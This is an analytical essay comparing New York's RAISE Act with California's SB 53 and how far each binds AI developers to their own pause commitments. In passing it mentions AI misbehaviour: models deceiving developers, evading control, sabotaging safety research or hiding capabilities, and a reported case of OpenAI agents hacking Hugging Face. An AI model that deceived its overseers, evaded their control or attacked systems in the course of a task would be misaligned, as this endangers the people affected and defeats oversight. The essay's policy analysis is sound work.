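# Does New York's RAISE Act bind frontier AI developers more than California's SB 53?

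## The two laws and the promises they might hold a developer to

California and New York have laws aimed at the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they guard against catastrophe, and to comply with it. New York took most of its text from California's law, which raises the question of whether the RAISE Act changes much for a company already subject to SB 53. As of 4 December 2026 New York has not enforced its law, so any account of how the state will use it is an inference from the text, the state's preparations and the practice of comparable regulators.

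### Frameworks and promises to pause

Both laws call the required document a frontier AI framework. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines it as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A framework typically names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how the developer tests for them, and sets out the safeguards that apply if a model has them. According to the bill's findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information.

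A framework may also contain a pause commitment, which is a published promise to stop or delay training or deployment if stated safeguards are not in place. For example, a developer might write, "If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to get past our safeguards." This promise has a trigger (the test result), something the developer will hold back (release) and a condition for going ahead (the experts' failure). It covers only release, so the developer could keep training the model.

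Neither law requires a developer to promise a pause. New York requires a framework to describe, among other things, the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations, and how the developer reviews those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy. A company could plausibly meet these requirements by describing a careful review and leaving the final decision to its chief executive. But if it writes a pause commitment into its framework, its duty to comply with the framework covers that commitment. The state can therefore hold developers only to pauses they have chosen to promise, and it matters a great deal how firmly it can do so.

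### Whom the laws cover

Coverage depends on the size of the model and the size of the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. Smaller ones must provide a short transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that businesses that only license someone else's model or build products on it are in neither group.

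In practice, this covers a handful of companies. When the New York bill passed in June 2025, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected it to apply to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's law, unlike California's, exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Neither limit is likely to exclude a company with customers in the state.

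Both laws address a narrow set of dangers. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk", a phrase New York copied, that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere and the lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A framework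 would therefore not have to include promises about, say, discriminatory outputs or children's use of chatbots.

Both laws also require a developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, and both define four kinds. Three involve harm that has already occurred: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) that results in death or injury; and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which can occur before anyone is harmed, is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

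### How New York's law came about

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which Gounardes introduced in the Senate on 27 March 2025. Both houses passed it on 12 June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not receive it until December. By long-standing custom, the New York legislature does not send a bill to the governor until she requests it.

During the delay, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which gave Hochul a finished alternative to the bill waiting for her. She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported, and at first treated it as her best offer. The legislators negotiated some provisions back in, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports instead of California's 15 days, an oversight office in the state's Department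 of Financial Services, and a higher maximum fine for repeat violations.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. She wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that she was signing it because she and the legislature had agreed to change it.

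In December 2025, Governor Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act. She and the legislature agreed on amendments at that time but enacted them three months later through a chapter amendment, a separate bill that changes a newly signed law on terms settled at signing. MultiState notes that no formal rule compels the legislature to pass the agreed changes, although no legislature has yet failed to do so. The governor's own announcement, reposted as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, listed the agreed fines and the new office as features of the law she had just signed, which contributed to the common mistake of dating the amendments to late 2025.

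Lawmakers introduced the amending bill in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026 and in the Senate as S8828 two days later. The Senate passed its version on 28 January and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

Under that timetable, the original RAISE Act seems to have been in force, on paper, for a little over a week. The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which by a plain count was 19 March 2026. The amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027 became law eight days later. Both houses had already passed the replacement by the time the original took effect, so nobody had much reason to rely on it.

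### What the amendment took out

The amendment replaced the whole June article. The most important sentence it removed barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct. The June text also required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

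The penalties also shrank. The first version of the bill capped fines at 5% of what a developer spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The version that passed in June replaced the percentages with ceilings of $10 million and $30 million, and the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The June version also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The enforcement section of the amended article provides only for fines.

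The amendment also changed who had to comply. The June bill covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models made by "distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train a cheaper one with similar capabilities. The $500 million revenue test replaced both criteria. A laboratory with plenty of investors' money but little revenue could have been covered under the old rule and would now be exempt. According to Route Fifty, the old rule would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenues.

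Two provisions useful to an investigator also disappeared. The June text let the Attorney General see a developer's safety protocol on request, and allowed redactions only where federal law required them. Developers also had to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The duty to undergo independent audits was dropped before the bill passed, not by the later amendment, though accounts differ. The original March version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance and to publish the auditor's report. The Consumer Technology Association was still opposing that requirement on 9 June 2025, arguing in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) that no adequate auditing industry existed. The version that both houses passed three days later, the New York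 State Senate's S6953-B, contains no audit clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* nevertheless lists an annual independent audit among the law's requirements, which looks like a holdover from an earlier version. Protections for employees who report risks were also dropped before passage. Bores's office explained that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct.

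Some of the changes made the law stricter for developers. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. The June text required a developer to "implement" a safety protocol, and the amended text adds an express duty to comply with the framework.

### The clause closest to a duty to pause

The deployment ban would have worked much like the hypothetical promise above, except that the legislature would have imposed it. The developer would have had to hold the model back for as long as the risk was unreasonable.

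Suppose a company's tests show that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon, its safeguards fail, and the company releases it anyway. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have sued over the release itself and asked a court to order the model withdrawn. That would have been true even if the company had never promised to pause, or had deleted that promise from its published protocol the week before. Under the amended text, a case about the decision to release depends on showing that the release contradicted something in the framework, which the developer writes and can revise.

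As written, the bill's ban on unreasonably risky models set an objective test, and the Attorney General could have disputed a developer's view of its own model. MultiState described the ban as covering models that the developer itself determined to be unreasonably risky, which would have left that judgement to the company, but the bill has no such wording.

Even so, the ban did not amount to a general duty to pause. It applied to deployment, which in the June text included a company's own use of a model as well as release to others, but it exempted training, development and evaluation, so a developer could have kept building a more dangerous system indefinitely. The bill also did not define "unreasonable". The Attorney General would have had to show a court that a risk of mass casualties was unreasonable before any had occurred, with experts on both sides and no precedent. It is hard to say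 how often a state would have brought such a case. The ban might have had its main effect through the advice that cautious company lawyers would have given before a launch.

### Why the governor, the sponsors and the industry wanted what they wanted

Vagueness was one of the industry's main complaints. Five days after the bill passed, Hedger (2025) urged a veto on behalf of the trade association NetChoice. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, he argued that terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" gave developers no way to know what was lawful. He also objected to a patchwork of state rules and to holding developers liable for misuse by others, which he compared to blaming a carmaker for a speeding driver.

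The comparison with the carmaker is weaker than the point about vagueness. The June text counted harm done by another person against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill also gave injured people no right to sue under it. But a company deciding whether to launch a model would have struggled to tell where unreasonable risk began.

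In her memorandum, Hochul made a similar complaint about specificity. In her public statement, she gave a different reason, saying that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The second reason probably explains more of the outcome. If imprecision had been the only problem, the legislature could have defined "unreasonable risk" and kept the ban. California's law had no such ban, so aligning with it meant dropping New York's.

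The sponsors had argued that basic safety rules make progress possible. Bores (2025), in an opinion piece urging Hochul to sign, likened the bill to building codes, which do not stop construction. The analogy fits the June text better than the amended one, because a building code forbids unsafe buildings rather than just holding builders to their own published plans. Both sponsors still treated the compromise as a victory. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling.

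OpenAI and Anthropic both came to support the final version, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and both saw an advantage in two large states having similar laws. OpenAI added that it would still prefer a single federal standard. Their support is some evidence that they expected the New York law to add little to their obligations under California's, though a company might also welcome a modest state law in the hope of avoiding a harsher one. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing from outside the industry, conclude in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that New York's law goes no further in substance than California's.

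### How to tell whether New York adds anything

A developer that regrets promising to pause will weigh what it would lose by waiting against what it would lose by going ahead. The binding force of the promise is the part of the second loss that the developer should expect the law to impose for breaking or dropping the commitment.

If a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a state will discover a breach and win a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $100,000. Doubling either the chance or the fine doubles the expected fine. If the conduct is lawful, the expected fine is zero, however large the statutory maximum. A second state can therefore make a promise to pause more binding by forbidding more conduct, making it more likely that a state will find and prosecute a breach, or raising the penalty. New York's law has to do at least one of these in each situation where a promise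 might fail to make the promise more binding there.

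## When a developer breaks its published framework

A developer most clearly breaks a promise to pause when it releases the model while the promise is still on its website. Suppose a developer has made the promise about biological weapons described earlier, under which it can release a dangerous model only after outside experts have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. The experts get past them in two days, and the company releases the model anyway. That has been a violation in California since January 2026, and it will be one in New York from January 2027, under almost the same wording.

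When a breach is this clear, California already forbids everything New York forbids. If New York's law adds anything, it must be in the few words that differ or in cases where the breach is harder to establish.

### The wording of the two duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to comply with its published framework in section 22757.12(a), and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty for breaking that duty. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the equivalent duty in section 1421(1) and the penalty in section 1427(1).

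| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework | Same words |
| Contents | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters |
| Violation | A large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" | Same words |
| Remedy | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |
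| Who can sue | Only the Attorney General | The Attorney General |

Both laws list the ten matters in the same order. Besides the thresholds, mitigations and deployment reviews already mentioned, they include outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks", which is nearly right. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls the duties "largely identical" but notes that the laws use different verbs. Gluck thinks the difference may not be substantive, though New York's "handles" might modestly suggest that New York expects an account of what the company does in practice, while California would accept a higher-level one.

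Gluck's comparison omits the words "in detail" in New York's law, which probably matter more than the verb. A framework might say of mitigations only that the company applies safeguards in proportion to the risk. That describes an approach, but it would be hard to call it a detailed description of how the company handles risk. Both laws penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, so New York's Attorney General could sue over the thin framework itself, without waiting for the company to break it. California's Attorney General could try the same, but with less support in the statute's wording.

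A framework can be detailed, however, without committing the developer to much. A developer could write ten pages on its review committee, including the order in which members vote, and still leave the final decision to its chief executive. New York's wording puts pressure on developers to describe what they do, but not to say what they will refuse to do.

The RAISE Act may indirectly expand what California can enforce. A more detailed framework contains more commitments that a developer can break, such as which tests it runs, when, and who sees the results. If a developer publishes one framework for both states, which seems likely because of cost, any detail it adds to satisfy New York also becomes enforceable in California.

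Gluck also lists injunctions among New York's remedies, but the amended law no longer provides for them. California's clause does not either, so neither clause lets an attorney general stop a release that breaks the developer's framework.

### What an attorney general would have to prove

An attorney general suing a developer for breaking its framework has to show that the document is the framework the law refers to, that a sentence in it commits the developer to something, and that the developer broke that commitment. The state does not have to show that the release hurt anyone, or even that it was dangerous, because severity affects only the size of the penalty.

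Identifying which document is a developer's published framework may not be straightforward. OpenAI has two candidates. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026 according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, is the one it designates as its framework under California's law. OpenAI announced the latter as a governance document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". It says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also keeps a compliance document separate from its own safety policy.

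If a court accepts that designation, the duty to comply does not cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The state could respond that both laws define a framework by what it does, and that the Preparedness Framework does much of that, whatever OpenAI calls it. The state could also argue that the Frontier Governance Framework relies on the older document, because OpenAI writes there that the two together describe its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it governs deployment. Neither statute settles whether a developer's choice of label is conclusive.

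Whether a developer has broken its framework also depends on the wording. "We will not release a model until testing is complete" is a commitment, but a company that wrote "We aim to complete testing before release" has arguably kept to it if it tried and failed. Descriptions are harder to classify. If a framework says that the safety team reviews all test results before launch, there is a good argument that the developer has promised to do so next time. Both laws require developers to *describe* how they deal with the ten matters and then to comply with what they have written, so if descriptions did not bind, there would be little left to comply with. This argument does not cover sentences that use "may" or "where appropriate", because a developer that decides a step is not appropriate has followed them.

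### Honest mistakes and false statements

Both laws also forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

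The exemption applies only to statements, not to the duty to comply. Suppose a company launches a model and announces that it has finished all the tests its framework calls for. It sincerely believes this, but one team never ran its test. The announcement may well be exempt. The launch is still a failure to comply in both states, although an honest mistake would presumably count as a less severe violation and bring a smaller fine.

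The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to comply in one respect, because it applies wherever the developer makes the statement. A promise to pause is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, even if it appears in a blog post or in a safety policy that the company has kept out of its statutory framework. The statement was misleading if the company never meant to keep the promise, but that is difficult to prove. A company that meant the promise and later changed its mind did not make a false statement when it made the promise. The state would have a stronger case if the company left the promise on its website after deciding to ignore it.

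### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models in several areas of danger and requires extra safeguards at two levels, High and Critical. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

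Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). For models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

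OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

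The dispute is over one row of a table, which describes the risks of High cybersecurity capability in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no condition about autonomy. The condition comes from the risk column, where OpenAI warns that models able to get around its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI reads the columns together and concludes that a model without autonomy does not need the safeguard, because the risk it addresses arises only with autonomy.

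That reading has some basis, since the table is meant to match safeguards to risks. But the same cell requires safeguards against misuse only "for external deployment", and the drafters could have limited the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models in the same way. The Preparedness Framework also lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can show that safeguards against misalignment are good enough. That suggests OpenAI should have argued the point about autonomy when documenting its safeguards, rather than treating it as a reason to do without them. OpenAI could reply that if it properly established the model's lack of autonomy, it met the standard either way.

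Some outside readers had also found the row uncertain. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the state could contest the facts. Nolan reports that OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests, backed by its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" in hacking challenges. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is more demanding, since it requires that the model be able to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction.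 Still, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no conclusive test for that either.

An attorney general would also need evidence of how widely OpenAI's own staff and systems were using the model, and of what protections were in place there. The disputed safeguard applies to large-scale *internal* deployment, a point the public argument mostly passed over, so selling the model to customers would not establish a breach.

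On the wording alone, the Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument, but a prosecutor couldn't count on winning with it. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and no public case over the release has followed. The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a July incident in which the company's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Press accounts, such as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), describe claims under public nuisance law and the state's general unfair competition law, but do not mention the duty to comply with a framework.

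### Ambiguity as a defence

The trade association NetChoice attacked the phrase "unreasonable risk" in the original New York bill as too vague. That complaint is much weaker against the amended law, because developers now have to follow words they wrote themselves. A developer cannot easily argue that it had no fair warning of what its own sentence meant, though it can argue that the sentence has two reasonable meanings and that it followed one of them.

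It is uncertain how a court would respond. Courts commonly read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state, but they also tend to read provisions that impose penalties narrowly, and that would help the developer. A framework is not a contract or a statute, and neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 contains a rule for interpreting one. The Midas Project's fallback argument, that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release, in effect relies on the contract rule. The clarification in the system card does not obviously help OpenAI, because it was published with the model and the duty is to comply with the framework as published.

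Developers have a reason to weaken their promises whether or not ambiguity is a good defence. If it is, a developer that wants to keep its options open will write ambiguous promises. If it isn't, the developer's lawyers will remove promises or qualify them until they cannot be broken. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", keep to it and be honest about it. Because a company has so much freedom over its plan, it can protect itself more cheaply when drafting it than in court.

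### The same release under New York's law

New York's law does not reach back to February 2026. If OpenAI made the same release in February 2027, with the same framework and safeguards, and offered the model to customers in New York, the main claim would be the one already described. It would involve the same dispute over the table and the same need for evidence about internal use. The false-statement claim would also be the same. If OpenAI wrongly said that it had complied, it could argue that its reading was honest and reasonable. That argument would be a defense to the false-statement claim but would not excuse the missing safeguards.

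The words "in detail" would give New York's Attorney General a second claim. One of the ten matters that the framework must describe in detail is how the developer applies mitigations once its assessments show a danger. If OpenAI argued that its framework left open when the misalignment safeguards applied, the Attorney General could reply that the framework therefore did not describe in detail how OpenAI handles mitigations. OpenAI's defence against the first claim would thus strengthen the second. California's Attorney General could make a version of this argument, but a framework can describe a company's "approach" and still leave a good deal open.

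The claim would probably fail against the Preparedness Framework, which is long, defines its thresholds, and has a table of safeguards for each. One unclear row in that table does not mean the whole framework lacks detail.

The Frontier Governance Framework looks more open to challenge. In it, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, with a description and examples for each tier. OpenAI does not specify which safeguards go with which tier, but says it implements "appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to a model's capability and deployment. New York could plausibly ask for more detail. If it succeeded, OpenAI would have to describe its safeguards more fully and perhaps state when each one applies. OpenAI could still decide whether any of them had to be in place before a launch.

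### Promises firm enough to break

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains a pause commitment. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that sufficiently minimise it. The sentence is not qualified by "may" or "where appropriate", and it would count as a commitment in both New York and California.

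The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether a model exceeds it, using what it calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the company concludes that the risk is acceptable, the promise doesn't apply, no matter how many outside experts disagree. The state could win if internal records showed that OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable and launched anyway, or had made no judgement at all. But a company under commercial pressure is more likely to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

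The April 2025 Preparedness Framework goes further. In it, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt covers training as well as release and starts as soon as OpenAI rates the model Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework defines its top cybersecurity tier in almost the same way as the older document's Critical level, but does not commit OpenAI to a halt at that tier. OpenAI has not designated the Preparedness Framework, which contains the stronger promise, as its legal framework.

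Even the stronger promise leaves OpenAI discretion. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is within its own control. The company's leadership can also reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards. And if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, finds that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are specific enough that a developer with such a clause in its statutory framework would clearly breach it by quietly lowering its safeguards because a competitor had done so.

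OpenAI has since released a model at that level. Capital, citing Fortune, reports that the company presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. An attorney general who called the release a broken promise would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was binding, that it still included the halt, and that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that would end the halt.

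Promises about procedure are easier to enforce because an investigator can check whether the company kept them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that models undergo a set of evaluations before deployment and that it will reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. The evaluations matter for pausing, because a company that skips them will not discover that it ought to stop.

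The Midas Project's later complaint was about procedure. According to Capital, the group said in September that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for Astra or for two earlier releases, the preview and full versions of GPT-5.6, although its framework provides for such tiers. But OpenAI undertakes to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which weakens the claim that it broke its framework. The group may have a stronger case under a separate duty in both laws. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and of their results. If OpenAI assigned tiers but left them out of its published reports, it may have broken that duty. If it assigned none, it would have to explain why assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row.

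OpenAI denied any violation and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. That reply could weaken its legal position. If OpenAI relies on assessments made under the Preparedness Framework to satisfy the law, a state has a better argument that this framework is part of what the law requires it to follow. If a court agreed, the duty to comply would cover the promise to halt development, in California now and in New York from January.

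## When a developer rewrites its framework

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by first removing it from its framework. Anthropic withdrew one of the industry's oldest pause commitments in February 2026, eight weeks after California's law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and how capable a model had to be to need each one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In Anthropic's words, the promise applied "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with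 the safety procedures.

Anthropic began to soften this promise in October 2024, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), which compares successive versions of AI developers' safety policies. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the general pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" when a model needed safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic said in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

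Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept a narrower commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to monitor models during training and compare them with any existing model that needed the ASL-3 security standard. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that it was sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy in its opening summary as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

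Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic puts its most demanding safety standards in the industry-wide group and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that pausing alone creates a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others with weaker protections continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, but the new policy releases Anthropic from its old promise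 to pause when rivals are pressing ahead, which is when such a promise is most needed.

### The conditions that remain

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could make two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

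Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, one careful and one reckless, are all close to building a highly capable model. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong protections. A close race with at least one careless competitor seems at least as likely as either situation the policy covers.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times without restoring the old promise. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) stated more clearly in version 3.1, from April 2026, that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026 and the latest that Zhu's September study covers, keeps both conditions. It adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. A company could keep that promise by briefly considering a pause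 and then going ahead.

### Which document counts under the law

Before Anthropic withdrew the promise, it had publicly separated its Responsible Scaling Policy from its SB 53 framework. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53" and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it also named the compliance framework among the documents through which it addresses the RAISE Act.

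Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework mentions no commitment to pause, but it could have left one out. According to the summary, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and explains how the company sorts models into risk tiers, applies safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

The framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, shows that Anthropic revises this legal document to match its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 July 2026, it revised the framework's threshold for AI systems that automate research to match a change it had made to the policy 16 days earlier. In June, it had updated the framework with terminology from versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the policy. No entry records adding or removing a pause commitment. Zhu also found that Anthropic had removed the framework's three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders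 cannot check the changelog against them. A state suing over something Anthropic did in January 2026 would first have to obtain the January version.

If a court accepts Anthropic's choice of document, California's duty to comply never covered a pause promised only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could have ignored that promise in January 2026 without breaching that duty. The state could reply, as it could with OpenAI, that the laws define a framework by its contents and not its label. It helps Anthropic's case that the company separated the two documents before the law took effect and has consistently kept them separate since.

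The ban on false statements covers both documents. But Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, and there is no evidence that it had stopped intending to keep the promise before withdrawing it.

California does not appear to have responded publicly to the February change. On Anthropic's account of which document counts as its statutory framework, that framework did not change that day, so the state had little to respond to. Anthropic had written in December that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It abandoned this one openly, publishing the policy and explaining the change, but on its own account of the law it had no duty to do either.

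### The 30-day rule

A company that puts its pause commitment in its statutory framework can still withdraw it. Section 1421(2)(b) of New York's law and the matching provision in California's require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law requires a regulator's approval or a waiting period, and neither prohibits a developer from weakening its commitments.

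California's law does not define a material modification, as Zhu notes. Deleting a pause commitment would surely count. Replacing "we will pause" with "we aim to pause" should count too, but a developer might call it a clarification.

Anthropic's own rule for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a stricter publication deadline than either law. The company commits to publishing a new version on or before the day it takes effect, while both laws allow publication up to 30 days after the change.

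### One release and three possible dates

Under its promise about biological weapons, the developer in the earlier example can release the model only if outside experts fail to get past the safeguards. On 1 March 2027 the experts get past them. The company releases the model anyway on 15 March, when both laws are in force. Whether it has broken the law depends on when it dropped the promise.

**The company drops the promise before the release.** On 10 March it adopts a new framework that omits the promise, and it must publish that framework by 9 April. The release on 15 March is consistent with the new framework, so it is probably lawful in both states. If the company waits until the deadline to publish, the public will learn about the change 25 days after the release.

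On 15 March the old promise is still on the company's website. A state could argue that only a published framework counts, since otherwise a company could break a promise and later claim to have dropped it the week before. The company could reply that a 30-day period for publishing changes makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication. Neither law settles the point. The company would also risk a claim that the old promise had become misleading. It could avoid both problems by publishing the new framework before the release.

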